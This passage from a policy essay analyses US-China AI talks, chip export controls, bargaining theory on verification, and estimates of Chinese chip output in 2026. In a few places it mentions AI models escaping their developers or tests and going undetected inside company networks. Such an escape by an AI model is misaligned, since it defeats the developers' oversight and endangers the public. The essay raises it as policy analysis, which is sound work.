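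Beijing retaliated more strongly against other American measures. On June 22 it barred exports of dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses, to ten American companies, including the rare-earth producer MP Materials. The commerce ministry said it was responding to Washington's expansion of its list of Chinese "military-industrial" companies, according to Global Times' *China adds 10 US entities to export control list* (2026). On August 5 Beijing tightened export controls on drones and their parts, began a security review of imported printers and copiers, and put six American organizations on a countermeasure list. China Daily's *China hits back at US with countermeasures* (2026) describes these measures as a response to a series of restrictions on Chinese companies.

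China therefore sometimes carries out its threats of countermeasures. But it chose trade measures and did not disrupt the AI talks. Its negotiators met the Americans to discuss AI less than seven weeks after the August package.

### AI joins the trade talks

They met in New York on September 20, during a round of trade negotiations led by Vice-Premier He Lifeng and Bessent. China's commerce ministry called the meeting the first dialogue on AI under the two countries' trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The round also dealt with tariffs and an extension of the truce.

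Xi visited Washington later that week. The two governments announced a regular dialogue on AI, with the next round in November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) and the White House gave much the same account, though the White House called the technology "super intelligence." *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) points out that the White House did not say what would count as an incident.

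These were the most concrete results so far, and there is no sign that Washington loosened the chip controls to get them. That counts against the view that the controls prevent talks. It also gives some support to Singer's advice to reject chips-for-safety deals, since the two governments achieved more in September than in Geneva. But with trade negotiators in charge, it will be harder to keep the AI talks as narrow as Singer wants.

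Washington had its own reservations. Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House science office, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance."

Yuyuan Tantian, the CCTV-affiliated account, described what the November round might cover. Its post, which Wallstreetcn republished as *What Will China and the US Discuss in November's AI Dialogue?*, lists three possible subjects:

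- common standards for grading AI risks, including what counts as a serious loss of control;
- rules for reporting incidents, such as a model escaping from its developer, including which ones to report, how soon, and what happens if a government fails to do so;
- a place for AI in wider exchanges between the two countries, with more say for China and other governments.

People close to the Chinese negotiating team said that time had been very short in September and that the two sides planned to take up specific problems in November.

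In October Washington ordered its civilian agencies to stop using Chinese AI products. China's commerce ministry condemned the order but also asked Washington to "make good use" of the AI dialogue, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026). The ministry may have meant that safety talks should continue despite the dispute, or that China would raise the dispute in those talks. If it meant the latter, McGuire was right about how Beijing would use them.

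### The rule and the summit of November 2026

By mid-November the two governments had promised to discuss AI again within weeks, and Trump was about to leave for the APEC summit in Shenzhen. Bessent said work on a new round had begun and the governments were building a direct line for warnings about serious incidents, according to Sputnik's *US Treasury Secretary: US and China Launch a New Round of AI Dialogue* (2026). BIS released the remote-access rule on November 16, and it took effect on November 19, the day Trump and Xi met.

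This is the closest thing to a test of the critics' prediction, because the rule came after Beijing had agreed to talks but before they were due to take place. Washington had also just signed an agreement on AI supply chains with nine other countries. When a reporter asked China's foreign ministry whether that agreement would affect the summit, its spokesperson objected to closed and exclusive circles in AI but said only that the two sides were in touch about the meeting, according to Zeng (2026), in *Foreign Ministry: China and the US Remain in Contact over the Leaders' Meeting*.

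Beijing reacted more sharply to the rule. On November 17 the foreign ministry called it "typical economic coercion," according to Xinhua's report of that title (2026). The commerce ministry expressed strong dissatisfaction, said the rule departed from understandings between the two presidents, and threatened countermeasures if Washington went ahead, which it had not done in June. But it also asked Washington to return to consultation. In the full Chinese text of its statement, printed by National Business Daily (2026), the ministry does not mention the AI dialogue, either as something it might cancel or as a place to settle the dispute.

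Two days later the presidents met for about an hour. Xi had greeted Trump at the airport, which he had not done for any foreign leader since taking power in 2012, according to Ng (2026) in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

The leaders' agreement on AI was vague. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they discussed superintelligence without discussing what the word meant. The Chinese side stressed that AI must always remain under human control. Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but according to Voice of America, no written statement after the talks mentioned this.

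On the same day, Trump told the other APEC leaders that the United States opposed global regulation of AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). "Guardrails" could mean anything from a telephone line to a cap on training, and without an agreed text neither government can show that the other has broken its commitments.

Even so, Beijing did not let the rule disrupt the summit, perhaps because a public break with Trump would have damaged Xi's own event. Xi was hosting the leaders of the Asia-Pacific economies, and Ng writes that the meeting was a chance to show that Beijing could sustain engagement with Washington at the same time. Postponing a meeting of AI officials would have done Beijing much less harm, so the November dialogue was a better test of its willingness to disrupt talks than the summit was.

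It is unclear whether that dialogue took place. China's foreign ministry gave no date when a reporter asked in October. On November 24 a Caixin essay, *What Should China and the US Discuss Next on AI?* (2026), still had a caption saying the next round was set for November. Neither government had clearly announced a meeting by early December. If November passed without one, it would be the first sign in 2026 that Beijing was delaying AI talks after a tightening, though a crowded calendar or a delay in Washington might also explain it. If officials met quietly, the critics' prediction failed in the case where it was most likely to hold.

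It is also unclear whether Beijing has carried out its threat. There were no prominent reports of countermeasures against the rule by early December, although Washington had given Beijing another reason for them on November 23. That day, the Commerce Department blacklisted seven Asian firms, including a Singaporean subsidiary of Alibaba, over suspected chip diversion, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026).

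Beijing had reasons to wait. The presidents expected to meet again in Miami in December, the trade truce runs until January 10, and the rule's grace period for existing data centers lasts until mid-February. So a few quiet weeks are weak evidence that Beijing has decided to drop the matter.

### Why Beijing kept talking

One explanation is that the Chinese government now cares less about buying American chips. The Center reports that Chinese AI chips made up more than 41 percent of domestic shipments in 2025, while the share of Nvidia's revenue that came from China reportedly fell from over 20 percent to about 5 percent. Trivium argues that the controls even help Beijing by forcing Chinese companies to use Chinese chips. In that case, Beijing has kept talking because the controls hurt it less than Americans suppose, and it might respond very differently to McGuire's maximum pressure, which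 would also cut off chipmaking machines.

Chinese companies and their government want different things. The companies ordered H200s in large numbers and rented chips abroad. Trivium thought in May that officials would tolerate existing controls as long as Washington did not dramatically escalate them overnight. The November rule came closer to such an escalation than anything else in 2026, which may be why the commerce ministry's language hardened.

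The trade truce may matter more. He Lifeng and Bessent handle both AI and tariffs, so a Chinese official who wanted to walk out of the AI talks would have to consider the effect on the tariff and farm goods talks. AI is also a convenient subject for two presidents who want to show progress, as long as they discuss it in general terms. This explanation will look weaker if the truce lapses in January and the AI dialogue continues. If both stop, it will be impossible to tell whether the cause was chips or tariffs.

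It is also possible that Chinese leaders have become more worried about AI, as models grew more powerful in 2026 and some escaped their tests. If so, Washington and Beijing might be talking because of the shared danger that Beall describes.

American officials also choose when to tighten restrictions, and they may have held back measures they thought would make Beijing end the talks. If so, the record mostly shows how Beijing responds to restrictions it can tolerate. The November rule is a partial exception, because Washington released it at about the most awkward time possible.

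Tighter controls have not stopped Beijing from talking about AI. Easing the controls on the H20 and H200 did not bring prompt cooperation either, though Washington had mostly asked for money in return. This evidence weighs more against a simple version of the critics' argument than against the full one. Triolo and Mallaby also worry about what Beijing will agree to once the talks become demanding, and so far the talks have not been demanding.

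### What neither side has asked for

Since 2024 the United States and China have produced a statement on nuclear weapons, a regular dialogue, an incident channel and some general language about guardrails. None of these requires either country to admit an inspector, declare its chips or install a monitoring device, and neither government's public account of the talks mentions a proposal for any such measure. Beijing's willingness to meet Bessent is therefore little evidence of whether it would let Americans into a Chinese data center. We know just as little about whether Washington would let Chinese officials into an American one.

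The closest evidence on whether Beijing would accept mutual verification is mixed. Chinese fears about tracking in the H20 and American testing of the H200 both concerned one-way checks. CCTV's request for audits of American companies suggests that Chinese state media do not object to outside checks in principle, though they have said less about who would check Chinese companies.

The incident channel may raise the question of verification sooner than a pacing agreement would. Yuyuan Tantian calls for consequences for a government that fails to report a serious incident. But a model can escape inside a company's network without anyone outside noticing, and the company may prefer to keep quiet. To enforce a duty to report, each government would need a way to learn about undisclosed incidents in the other's laboratories. It could rely on spies and leaks, or ask for access.

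## What bargaining theory says about denial and consent

The talks so far do not show how chip controls would affect either government's consent to inspection. Political scientists have long studied the similar problem of why states that would both gain from an agreement often fight or arm instead. Their models do not predict what Beijing would do, but they help separate two easily confused effects of pressure, on the terms of an agreement and on the chance of reaching one. A weaker rival may have to accept worse terms if it signs, yet be no more likely to sign.

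### Why a costly conflict leaves room for a deal

Fearon (1995) argues in *Rationalist Explanations for War* that because war is costly, two governments that expect the same outcome from a war would both do better to settle on similar terms without fighting. A full explanation of a war therefore has to include what kept them from settling, as well as what each side hoped to gain.

Fearon imagines two players dividing $100. Either can start a war that costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of taking the whole sum. War is worth $30 to each player (half of $100, less $20), so both prefer any split that gives each of them more than $30. Fearon calls these splits the bargaining range. In general, if state A would win a war with probability p, and war would cost the two sides cA and cB as fractions of the prize, both would rather settle than fight if A's share is between p − cA and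 p + cB. The width of this range is the total cost of the war, cA + cB, and A's strength affects only where the range lies.

Fearon assumes that the sides can divide what they are fighting over, which may be hard if the winner of an AI race would gain lasting dominance. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, replies that even an indivisible prize leaves room for a deal, because the two sides could hold a lottery with the same odds as the war and avoid the destruction of fighting. But the loser might not accept the result. No government would settle the future of AI by lottery. The joint laboratory that Goldstein and Salib proposed is a more realistic way to share the prize, but it would also depend on each side keeping its word.

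### A race between a leader and a follower

The same reasoning applies to an AI race if the risk of catastrophe replaces the cost of war. The numbers in the following example are illustrative, since nobody knows the real ones.

Suppose advanced AI is worth 100 to the leader and the follower together. Racing carries a 20 percent chance of a catastrophe that leaves both with nothing, so it is worth 80 in total. If the follower wins the race with probability q, racing is worth 80q to the follower and 80(1 − q) to the leader.

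If they agree to slow down and monitor each other, the risk falls to 5 percent and the total rises to 95. The follower gets a share s of that total, which in practice might mean an allowance of chips, access to models or relief from export controls. Inspection lowers each side's payoff by 5. The follower accepts if 95s − 5 is at least 80q, and the leader accepts if 95(1 − s) − 5 is at least 80(1 − q).

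When q is 0.4, both sides accept any s from 0.389 to 0.442. If denial lowers q to 0.2, they accept any s from 0.221 to 0.274. The follower would then accept less than a quarter of the benefits, whereas before it required well over a third. But the range is no wider, because its width depends on the joint gain from agreeing, which is 5 (95 minus 10 for inspection minus 80) whatever the value of q.

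McGuire expects a wide American lead to produce terms that favor Washington, and in the example it does. He also expects the lead to make Beijing willing to sign, but a lower q alone is not enough for that, because as the follower's prospects in a race get worse, the leader's get better, and the leader reduces its offer by the same amount.

### When the two sides disagree about the odds

According to Fearon, rational governments can fail to reach a deal because each knows things about its own strength that the other does not, and has reasons to mislead the other about them. If both players in the $100 example are certain of winning, each expects $80 from a war, and no split of $100 can give both that much.

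The two sides could share what they know, but a weak state would gain by claiming to be strong. Fearon shows that in his model, if a state gives up nothing by making an announcement, the announcement does not change what the other side demands. Sometimes a state would also weaken itself by telling the truth. Before Japan attacked Russia in 1904, Russian leaders badly underestimated Japan's forces, but Japan could not have explained how it planned to win without spoiling the plan.

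In the AI example, suppose American officials believe that q is 0.2 and Chinese officials believe that it is 0.4. The Americans will concede a share of no more than 0.274, and the Chinese will insist on at least 0.389. They could have made a deal if they had agreed on either value of q. A joint gain of 5 can cover a disagreement about q of only about six percentage points (5/80 = 0.0625).

American estimates of Huawei's output differ widely. Beijing might exaggerate that output to make the controls seem futile, or hide it to avoid provoking new ones. A joint count of chips would narrow the disagreement, but the two governments would first have to agree to the count.

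Fearon says a signal is informative only if sending it has drawbacks that would deter a weaker state. China might be sending such a signal by blocking H200s, because a government that expected its own chips to stay poor would find it harder to turn down better ones. But the signal is ambiguous, since Beijing might also block them simply to protect Huawei's sales.

### When the follower expects to catch up

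A deal can also fail even when both sides agree on all the facts. A commitment problem arises when one side will later have the power and the motive to break or reopen the deal. Fearon uses this idea to explain preventive war. A declining state may attack a rising one even if it never expects the rising state to attack, "because it fears the peace it will have to accept" later. The rising state would like to promise moderation, but nobody could hold it to the promise once it was stronger.

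Powell turns this into a general condition. He considers what each side could lock in by acting today, for example by going to war. Bargaining breaks down if

δM₁(t+1) − M₁(t) > B − [M₁(t) + M₂(t)].

Here M₁ is what the rising side could lock in, M₂ is what the declining side could lock in, B is the total the two could share in peace, and δ is a discount on future benefits. The left-hand side measures how much stronger the rising side will become, and the right-hand side is the surplus from agreeing. A deal fails if the shift in power is larger than that surplus.

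Suppose q is 0.2 today and both sides expect it to reach 0.4 before the race is decided. Racing at today's odds is worth 64 to the leader, so it needs 69 of the 95 to do as well after its inspection costs. That leaves 26 for the follower, or 21 after its own inspection costs, but the follower can expect 32 if it waits. In Powell's terms, the follower's position will improve by 16 (from 16 to 32), while the surplus is only 5. The follower could promise to accept 21, but the leader would expect it to demand more as soon as its odds improved.

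This result holds only if the leader can act on today's odds. If American companies could win the race before China's new chip plants opened, perhaps by automating AI research, Washington would have a real alternative to a deal. If they could not, both sides would bargain expecting q to be 0.4, and the acceptable shares would again run from 0.389 to 0.442. A deal would then be possible, but the present American lead would not improve the terms for Washington.

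McGuire's argument is strongest on this point. If tight controls kept q at 0.2 permanently, they would remove the shift that prevents a deal. Critics who think the controls drive China to build its own chip industry use the same logic to reach the opposite conclusion. In their view, the controls would lower q today and raise it later, which is the worst combination for an agreement. The two sides therefore disagree mostly about how fast China can replace foreign chips.

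### Chips as a concession

Commitment problems also affect proposals to trade chips for monitoring. Fearon points out that states often bargain over sources of power, such as strategic territory. In 1939 Finland refused to give the Soviet Union a few small islands, largely because the Finns thought Stalin would use them to press for more. Advanced chips are a similar concession, because they would help Chinese laboratories catch up and so strengthen Beijing's position in the next negotiation.

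That seems to support Singer's advice to reject any exchange of chips for safety. But Powell discusses later work by Fearon in which the two sides never fight if power changes smoothly with each concession. The rising side makes a series of demands, each the most the other side will accept. Fighting becomes possible when a single concession makes power jump. In one version of the model, war destroys a fraction d of the prize, and only a jump of at least d/(1 − d) is sure to cause a fight. If war destroyed 20 percent of the prize, the rising side's chance of winning would have to jump by at least 25 percentage points to make a fight certain.

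A shipment of a few thousand H200s would be a small concession, while the machines to make advanced chips might be a very large one. An exchange of chips for access is therefore less likely to break down if it is made in small lots. But small lots do not protect the American lead. In the model, the declining side avoids war but keeps making concessions, which is roughly what opponents of chip sales predict.

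### What inspectors learn

States seldom let inspectors in, even when doing so could avoid an arms race. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) attributes this to a trade-off between transparency and security. In its model, one state might arm and the other wants to be sure that it hasn't. Inspections must be likely enough to catch cheating that they deter it, but they must not reveal so much that the inspecting state would rather exploit the information than keep the agreement. Sometimes no level of inspection meets both requirements, and then no deal is possible.

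In the model, if inspectors learned nothing except whether the other side was cheating, the two states could always make a deal, however tempting it was to cheat, because they could increase inspection until cheating was no longer worthwhile. Coe and Vaynman show in an appendix that their main results also hold when both states can arm, as they could under mutual verification.

Leaving out the discount on future benefits, a state under inspection will comply if

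[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ λG − k.

In this formula, λ is the chance that a secret project succeeds in a given period, τ is the chance that inspectors detect it, S is the surplus from the agreement, G is the gain from a successful project, and k is the project's cost. The left side is what a cheater expects to lose, and it includes λ because the other side finds out when the project succeeds.

Suppose a hidden Chinese project has a 10 percent chance of success in each period, success is worth 20, and the project's cost is negligible. With a surplus of 5, inspectors need a 33 percent chance of detecting it. If denial leaves China with fewer chips to hide and cuts the project's chance of success to 5 percent, inspectors need only a 16 percent chance of detecting it. So denial can make verification of China easier, which is a good reason to keep some controls during an agreement.

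Denying China chips does not make it any easier to verify what the United States is doing. A country with many more chips can hide a more capable project. If a hidden American project had a 20 percent chance of success, Chinese inspectors would need a 75 percent chance of detecting it. These figures assume that the side under inspection gets the whole surplus from the agreement. In a mutual agreement the two sides would share the surplus, so both sides' inspectors would need a higher chance of detection.

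### How mistrust can remove the gain

Triolo and other critics of the controls in effect argue that denial raises the cost of inspection to China, which would have to worry that the findings might shape the next export rule. Suppose the follower's inspection cost rises from 5 to 11 as a result. Together, the two sides then get 79 from the agreement (95 minus 5 minus 11) and 80 from racing. The joint gain of 5 has become a loss of 1, so no choice of s can make both sides accept.

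This differs from lowering q because adjusting the shares can offset a change in bargaining strength, but not an agreement that leaves the two sides with less in total than a race. We can't tell from the example whether the real cost is nearer 5 or 11. China's complaints about tracking in the H20 and American testing of the H200 suggest that mistrust adds to the cost, but nobody has measured how much.

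Treating exposure as a deduction from each side's payoff also simplifies Coe and Vaynman's argument. In their model, what inspectors learn makes their own side stronger if the agreement collapses. Suppose American inspectors learned enough to reduce q from 0.2 to 0.1, and inspection otherwise lowered each side's payoff by 5, as before. The leader could then get 72 by racing, while the follower could get 16 by racing without admitting inspectors. Together they would want at least 88 from an agreement, but it would yield only 85 after the deductions for inspection. Knowing that Washington would be tempted to exploit the inspections would be enough for Beijing to refuse them, even without evidence that Washington planned to do so.

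A third party could do the monitoring and report only whether each side had complied. Coe and Vaynman think this could avoid the trade-off in principle, but only if both states trusted the third party to report honestly and keep the other's spies out. Iraq had reason to doubt that the inspectors it received in the 1990s met these conditions. Better satellites and other remote sensors would also help by reducing the need for inspectors. Harack and colleagues propose devices that report only a verdict, which would serve the same purpose as a neutral inspector but would not conceal chip counts.

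Coe and Vaynman also expect open societies to find agreements easier, because outsiders can learn more about them without inspectors. China publishes less about its laboratories and armed forces than the United States does, so inspectors would probably learn more there that they didn't already know.

### Why AI is a difficult technology to inspect

In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe compare 24 technologies that states have used to arm themselves. They ask how easily an outsider can distinguish a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, which determines how closely inspectors have to look. They also ask how widely a country's armed forces and economy use it, which determines what else inspectors might see.

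Warships are widely used, but they look different from cargo ships and take years to build, so the naval powers of the 1920s could limit them without inspections. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, so inspectors have to go inside. But nuclear plants are separate from most other military and commercial activity, so inspectors learn little about anything else.

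The prospects for agreement are worst when a technology is widely used and its military and civilian versions are hard to tell apart. Vaynman and Volpe call this the "dead zone." It includes drones, cyber weapons and modern space systems, and states have failed to agree on limits for nearly all of them. Vaynman and Volpe expect efforts to control AI to face "insurmountable challenges" for the same reasons. A military AI system may differ from a civilian one only in its code, and a government that revealed the code might expose many other systems that depend on it.

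That verdict is too strong for a pacing agreement. Vaynman and Volpe discuss limits on military uses of AI, whereas a pacing agreement would cap all large training runs, military or commercial. Inspectors would therefore not have to tell military models from commercial ones, though they would still have to distinguish large training runs from other work on the same chips.

A cap on all frontier training would also delay useful civilian AI. Coe and Vaynman observe that the powers of the 1930s could have made limits on mechanized armies easier to check by banning civilian vehicles too, but this would have done great harm to their economies. In the numerical example, the joint gain would disappear if the harm from delaying civilian AI totaled more than 5 for the two countries.

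Inspectors enforcing a broad cap could still see secrets, because the same data center may serve banks, hospitals and the armed forces. Nuclear inspections suggest a partial remedy, which is to require companies to train frontier models at separate sites. Inspectors could then watch those sites closely and learn less about everything else, though they would still have to check ordinary data centers for hidden training runs.

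Vaynman and Volpe suggest that governments might do better to limit behavior than capabilities. They could agree, for example, not to use AI for certain kinds of attack, and watch for the effects of such attacks. This would need little inspection, as would MacCarthy and Schonander's proposal for talks without treaty limits. But with limits on behavior, a government can respond to a violation only after the damage is done. That may be tolerable for an ordinary cyberattack, but not for an AI system that its developer can no longer control.

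### Equal terms

Governments often find equal terms easier to defend at home than a share that reflects their bargaining strength. If domestic politics requires an equal split (s = 0.5), each side gets 42.5 after paying for inspection. The leader could get 48 by racing when q is 0.4 and 64 when q is 0.2, so it would refuse an equal split in both cases. Both sides would accept one only near parity, when q is between about 0.47 and 0.53.

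So denial makes an equal agreement less likely, but does not by itself make an unequal one less likely. Salib and Goldstein's claim that China will refuse permanent second place depends on this effect. Vaynman and Volpe observe that China seems unwilling to consider arms control until it catches up with the United States. If China maintains this position, controls will delay an agreement for as long as they keep China behind.

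There is some room for compromise, because each government could admit the same number of inspectors on the same notice while the United States kept a larger allowance of chips. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* calls for another look at the assumption that arms control must preserve parity and symmetry. Beijing might still reject unequal allowances, especially if the treaty had no date for revising them.

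### How dangerous the race is

So far the example has assumed that the risk of catastrophe is 20 percent however close the race is. But laboratories in a close race may test their models less carefully, as Anthropic argues. Suppose the risk is 30 percent when q is 0.4. Racing is then worth 70, and the joint gain from agreeing rises from 5 to 15. The acceptable shares run from 0.347 to 0.505, so the leader would barely accept equal terms.

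Goldstein and Salib's case for a truce relies on this effect, but the effect does not solve the commitment problem. If q is 0.2 and the follower expects to reach 0.4, waiting is now worth 28 instead of 32, which is still more than the 21 the leader can offer.

The same effect complicates Anthropic's case for a wide lead. If the lead gave American laboratories time to be careful and reduced the risk to 15 percent, racing would be worth 85, as much as an agreement after inspection costs, and there would be no joint gain to bargain over. That need not be a bad outcome, since the reason to sign would have disappeared because racing had become safer. But anyone who wants both the lead and the treaty has to explain why the leader would still need the treaty.

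A deal also depends on whether the two governments agree about the danger. McGuire thinks Chinese leaders care more about falling behind than about catastrophe. Suppose the follower believes that racing is no riskier than an agreement, so that both are worth 95 before inspection costs, while the leader still sees a 20 percent risk. When q is 0.4, the follower demands a share of at least 0.453, more than the leader's maximum of 0.442. When q is 0.2, the follower demands at least 0.253, and the leader will offer up to 0.274. In this case, denial makes possible a deal that would otherwise fail, because a weaker follower's mistaken optimism adds less to the value it places on racing.

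This supports McGuire better than the simpler version of the example does, but only if the leader fears a catastrophe. Suppose the follower sees the risk and the leader does not. When q is 0.4, the leader will concede a share of at most 0.347, and the follower needs at least 0.389. When q is 0.2, the leader will concede at most 0.147, and the follower needs at least 0.221. There is no deal in either case, and denial widens the gap. A pressure campaign would therefore be more likely to end in an agreement if American leaders were convinced of the danger before they gained the advantage.

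### What the example leaves out

The example treats each country as a single person, but companies and political factions have interests of their own. Powell describes a government that prefers war to a better settlement because winning the war would help it stay in power. An American president might similarly reject a good agreement that looked weak at home, and Chinese officials who had promised self-sufficiency in chips might reject one that brought American chips back. The example also ignores other countries, which might keep racing after the two largest powers had stopped.

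In the example, the loser of the race gets nothing, but governments may fear something much worse, such as subjection to the winner. A worse loss would make racing less attractive to both sides if they judged the odds correctly, but it would make them more afraid of a broken agreement, so they would demand more inspection. Negotiators would also have to compare chips, model access, military advantage and tax revenue without a common unit, a difficulty that the single share s leaves out.

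A deal that would benefit both sides may still not happen. *War Is in the Error Term*, a reply to Fearon, argues that his conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that chance partly determines whether war breaks out in a given case. The same is probably true of agreements. With a joint gain of only 5, one leaked inspection report or one badly timed export rule could prevent a deal.

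## How long US control of advanced chips will last

A government that expects to catch up soon has little reason to accept poor terms now, so the argument over denial depends on how long American control of chips will last. That control could end if China stops needing foreign chips, if American firms lose their lead in total computing power, or if that lead stops determining who has the best models, and these could happen years apart. China is unlikely to match foreign chips before 2030, and the American lead in computing power will probably last at least that long, but Chinese models are already only months behind.

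### What China can make for itself

*How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimates that Huawei will produce about one twenty-fifth as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. The median estimate in the longer Epoch AI study it summarizes is that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend chips that year, which together could do as much arithmetic as 880,000 Nvidia H100s, while Nvidia will make 5.9 million chips, equal to 23 million H100s. Huawei's strongest chip, the Ascend 950, does about half as much arithmetic as an H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022.

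Huawei's main constraint now is high-bandwidth memory. Chinese companies stockpiled about 13 million stacks of it before American controls took effect around the end of 2024, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out this year. About 430,000 of the chips Huawei makes in 2026 will use memory that it stockpiled or that smugglers supplied in 2025. Another 80,000 will use memory smuggled this year, and 240,000 will use memory from two Chinese makers, CXMT and XMC. The remaining 750,000 will use slower, more ordinary memory, which suits only some AI work.

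Epoch AI calculates that with Chinese high-bandwidth memory alone, Huawei's output could stay around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028. This somewhat understates Huawei's output, because it leaves out chips with slower memory, which are half of this year's total. CXMT is also expanding fast, so Nvidia's advantage in usable memory should shrink from 73 times in 2026 to 11 times in 2028. But over the same two years, Nvidia's advantage in computing per gigabyte of memory should grow from 2.7 times to 9 times. Multiplying the two, Nvidia's overall advantage falls only from about 200 times to about 100.

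Huawei's chips are weaker partly because China cannot buy ASML's extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines. Epoch AI thinks Chinese engineers probably won't produce their own until after 2030. Until then SMIC, Huawei's manufacturing partner, has to print fine circuits in several passes on older machines, which is slower and costs more. SMIC's best mass-production process fits 113 million transistors on a square millimeter, about half as many as the TSMC process that Nvidia uses for its Rubin chips.

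Huawei hopes to get around this by stacking layers of circuits. It is starting with phone chips and plans to stack an Ascend chip in 2030. Chinese companies can still import most of the machines that bond the layers, because export controls don't cover them. But large chips are much harder to stack. Epoch AI calculates that at the same defect rate, half of two-layer stacks of phone-sized chips would work, compared with about 1 percent of stacks of the largest AI-sized chips. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship stacked chips in 2028.

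Epoch AI calculates that, even on optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory production, Huawei would make only 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030. Nvidia would make about seven times as many in 2028. China has other chip designers, but they need the same scarce memory.

Chinese laboratories may be able to do without foreign chips for some work much sooner than that. When DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips, Huawei sent engineers to help, but they could not complete a training run and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia. Running a finished model is easier, and in December 2026 DeepSeek said that Ascend 950 chips already handled substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model, according to TechNode. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines a claim by the delivery company Meituan that it trained a trillion-parameter model on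 50,000 Chinese chips.

Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* predicts that Chinese developers will keep preferring Western chips for training for at least a few years, because the software for Chinese chips is unstable and poorly documented. They could still train on Chinese chips at a higher cost. Denying China Western chips therefore makes a frontier model slower and more expensive for Chinese developers to build, but it will not prevent them from building one.

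### The lead in total computing power

Chinese firms have far more computing power than Huawei's output suggests, because they also buy, rent and smuggle American chips. In *America and China* (Freedom Frequency, Hoover Institution, November 2026), Dan Wang puts the American advantage at about seven to one. Parrack puts it at nine to one and the Institute for Progress at about ten. An earlier count, *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), found that the United States hosted about 75 percent of global AI supercomputer performance and China 15 percent, or five to one. The difference doesn't show that the gap has widened, because the 2025 study counted machines by location, and a Chinese company could be renting one in Virginia.

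The controls are only part of the reason for the gap. Kyle Chan told the House committee on competition with China in April 2026 that Chinese laboratories also have less money. Alibaba plans to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone. Part of the American lead would probably survive if Washington lifted the controls.

The gap between the largest US and Chinese sites is even wider than the gap between the national totals. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates from satellite images that Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia has the equivalent of 81,000 H100s in operation. The site is probably one of the largest AI data centers in China, but it has about 7 percent of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Epoch AI's directory entry *Huawei Horinger* projects that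 the site will reach 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028.

Horinger is still large enough to train a powerful model. If its chips ran at 40 percent of their top speed, they would perform 10²⁶ operations in about 36 days, while Colossus 2 could do the same in under three days. A developer with Colossus 2 can run many more experiments, but if 10²⁶ operations are enough to train a dangerous model, China can already train one on domestic chips. The absolute amount of computing power on each side can therefore matter more for safety than the size of the lead.

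The most useful projections of the national gap are Rhodium Group's, from December 2, 2026. Two assume the transactional policy, with Chinese companies renting from the big American cloud providers, and two assume strict enforcement and no H200 licenses. All four are for 2030, and the two for each policy differ in how well China expands its own chip production.

| American policy | Gap in 2027 | Gap in 2030 if Chinese production grows slowly | Gap in 2030 if it grows fast |
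|---|---|---|---|
| Transactional | 7 to 1 | 5 to 1 | 3 to 1 |
| Strict enforcement | 12 to 1 | 17 to 1 | 5 to 1 |

Strict enforcement works almost immediately, doubling the American lead in computing power in 2027 from 6:1 to 12:1. If the American total is the same with or without enforcement, this would halve Chinese firms' computing power that year. Most of the loss would presumably be chips that they could no longer rent or buy.

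Closing these routes can widen the gap only once. After that, the gap depends on how fast American companies and Chinese factories add chips, so Chinese production matters a great deal by 2030. If the United States has 100 units of computing power in every case, Chinese firms would have about 6 units under strict enforcement if Chinese production grows slowly and 20 if it grows fast. Under the transactional policy, they would have 20 and 33 units respectively. Fast growth adds 13 or 14 units under either policy, but it changes the ratio of US to Chinese computing power most under strict enforcement, because China then has few other chips.

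Epoch AI's figures on memory make slow growth look more likely, at least until 2028. Strict enforcement looks less likely. Rhodium Group expects an inconsistent mix of the two policies, because American officials fear Chinese retaliation and because technology executives' influence on the White House rises and falls. Meanwhile, China would keep building up its own chip industry.

### Smuggling and the Megaspeed case

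Nanos and colleagues find evidence of smuggling in trade statistics. The servers China reports importing from Taiwan are worth 75 times as much as those Taiwan reports exporting to China. China records where a server was made, while Taiwan records where it was first shipped, so a Taiwanese server that reaches China through Malaysia appears only in China's figures. Many of these could be ordinary servers, which are legal to sell. But the servers shipped through Malaysia and Indonesia average $350,000 to $450,000 each, and only AI servers cost that much.

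The trade in such servers came to at least about $11 billion in 2026. At $400,000 per eight-chip server, that is about 220,000 chips. Nanos and colleagues think 1.5 gigawatts of restricted chips have reached China over the years, which would be far more chips than that. They believe most came by other routes, especially re-export from the United States, but they withhold the detailed evidence from the public.

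The November rule may reduce this traffic. Nvidia has reportedly told its manufacturing partners to stop sending AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, and banks have paused loans for related data centers. It is too early to know whether smugglers will route servers through other countries.

The case of Megaspeed, a Singapore company, shows how much export controls depend on American officials' willingness to enforce them. US officials were investigating whether Megaspeed had supplied American computing power to Chinese customers. According to reports summarized by Rhodium Group, the Commerce Department paused the investigation after Nvidia's general counsel contacted BIS, and delayed blacklisting the company for months although Bessent and others wanted action. The department acted only after leaks about Jensen Huang's relationship with a Megaspeed executive made the case a national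 scandal.

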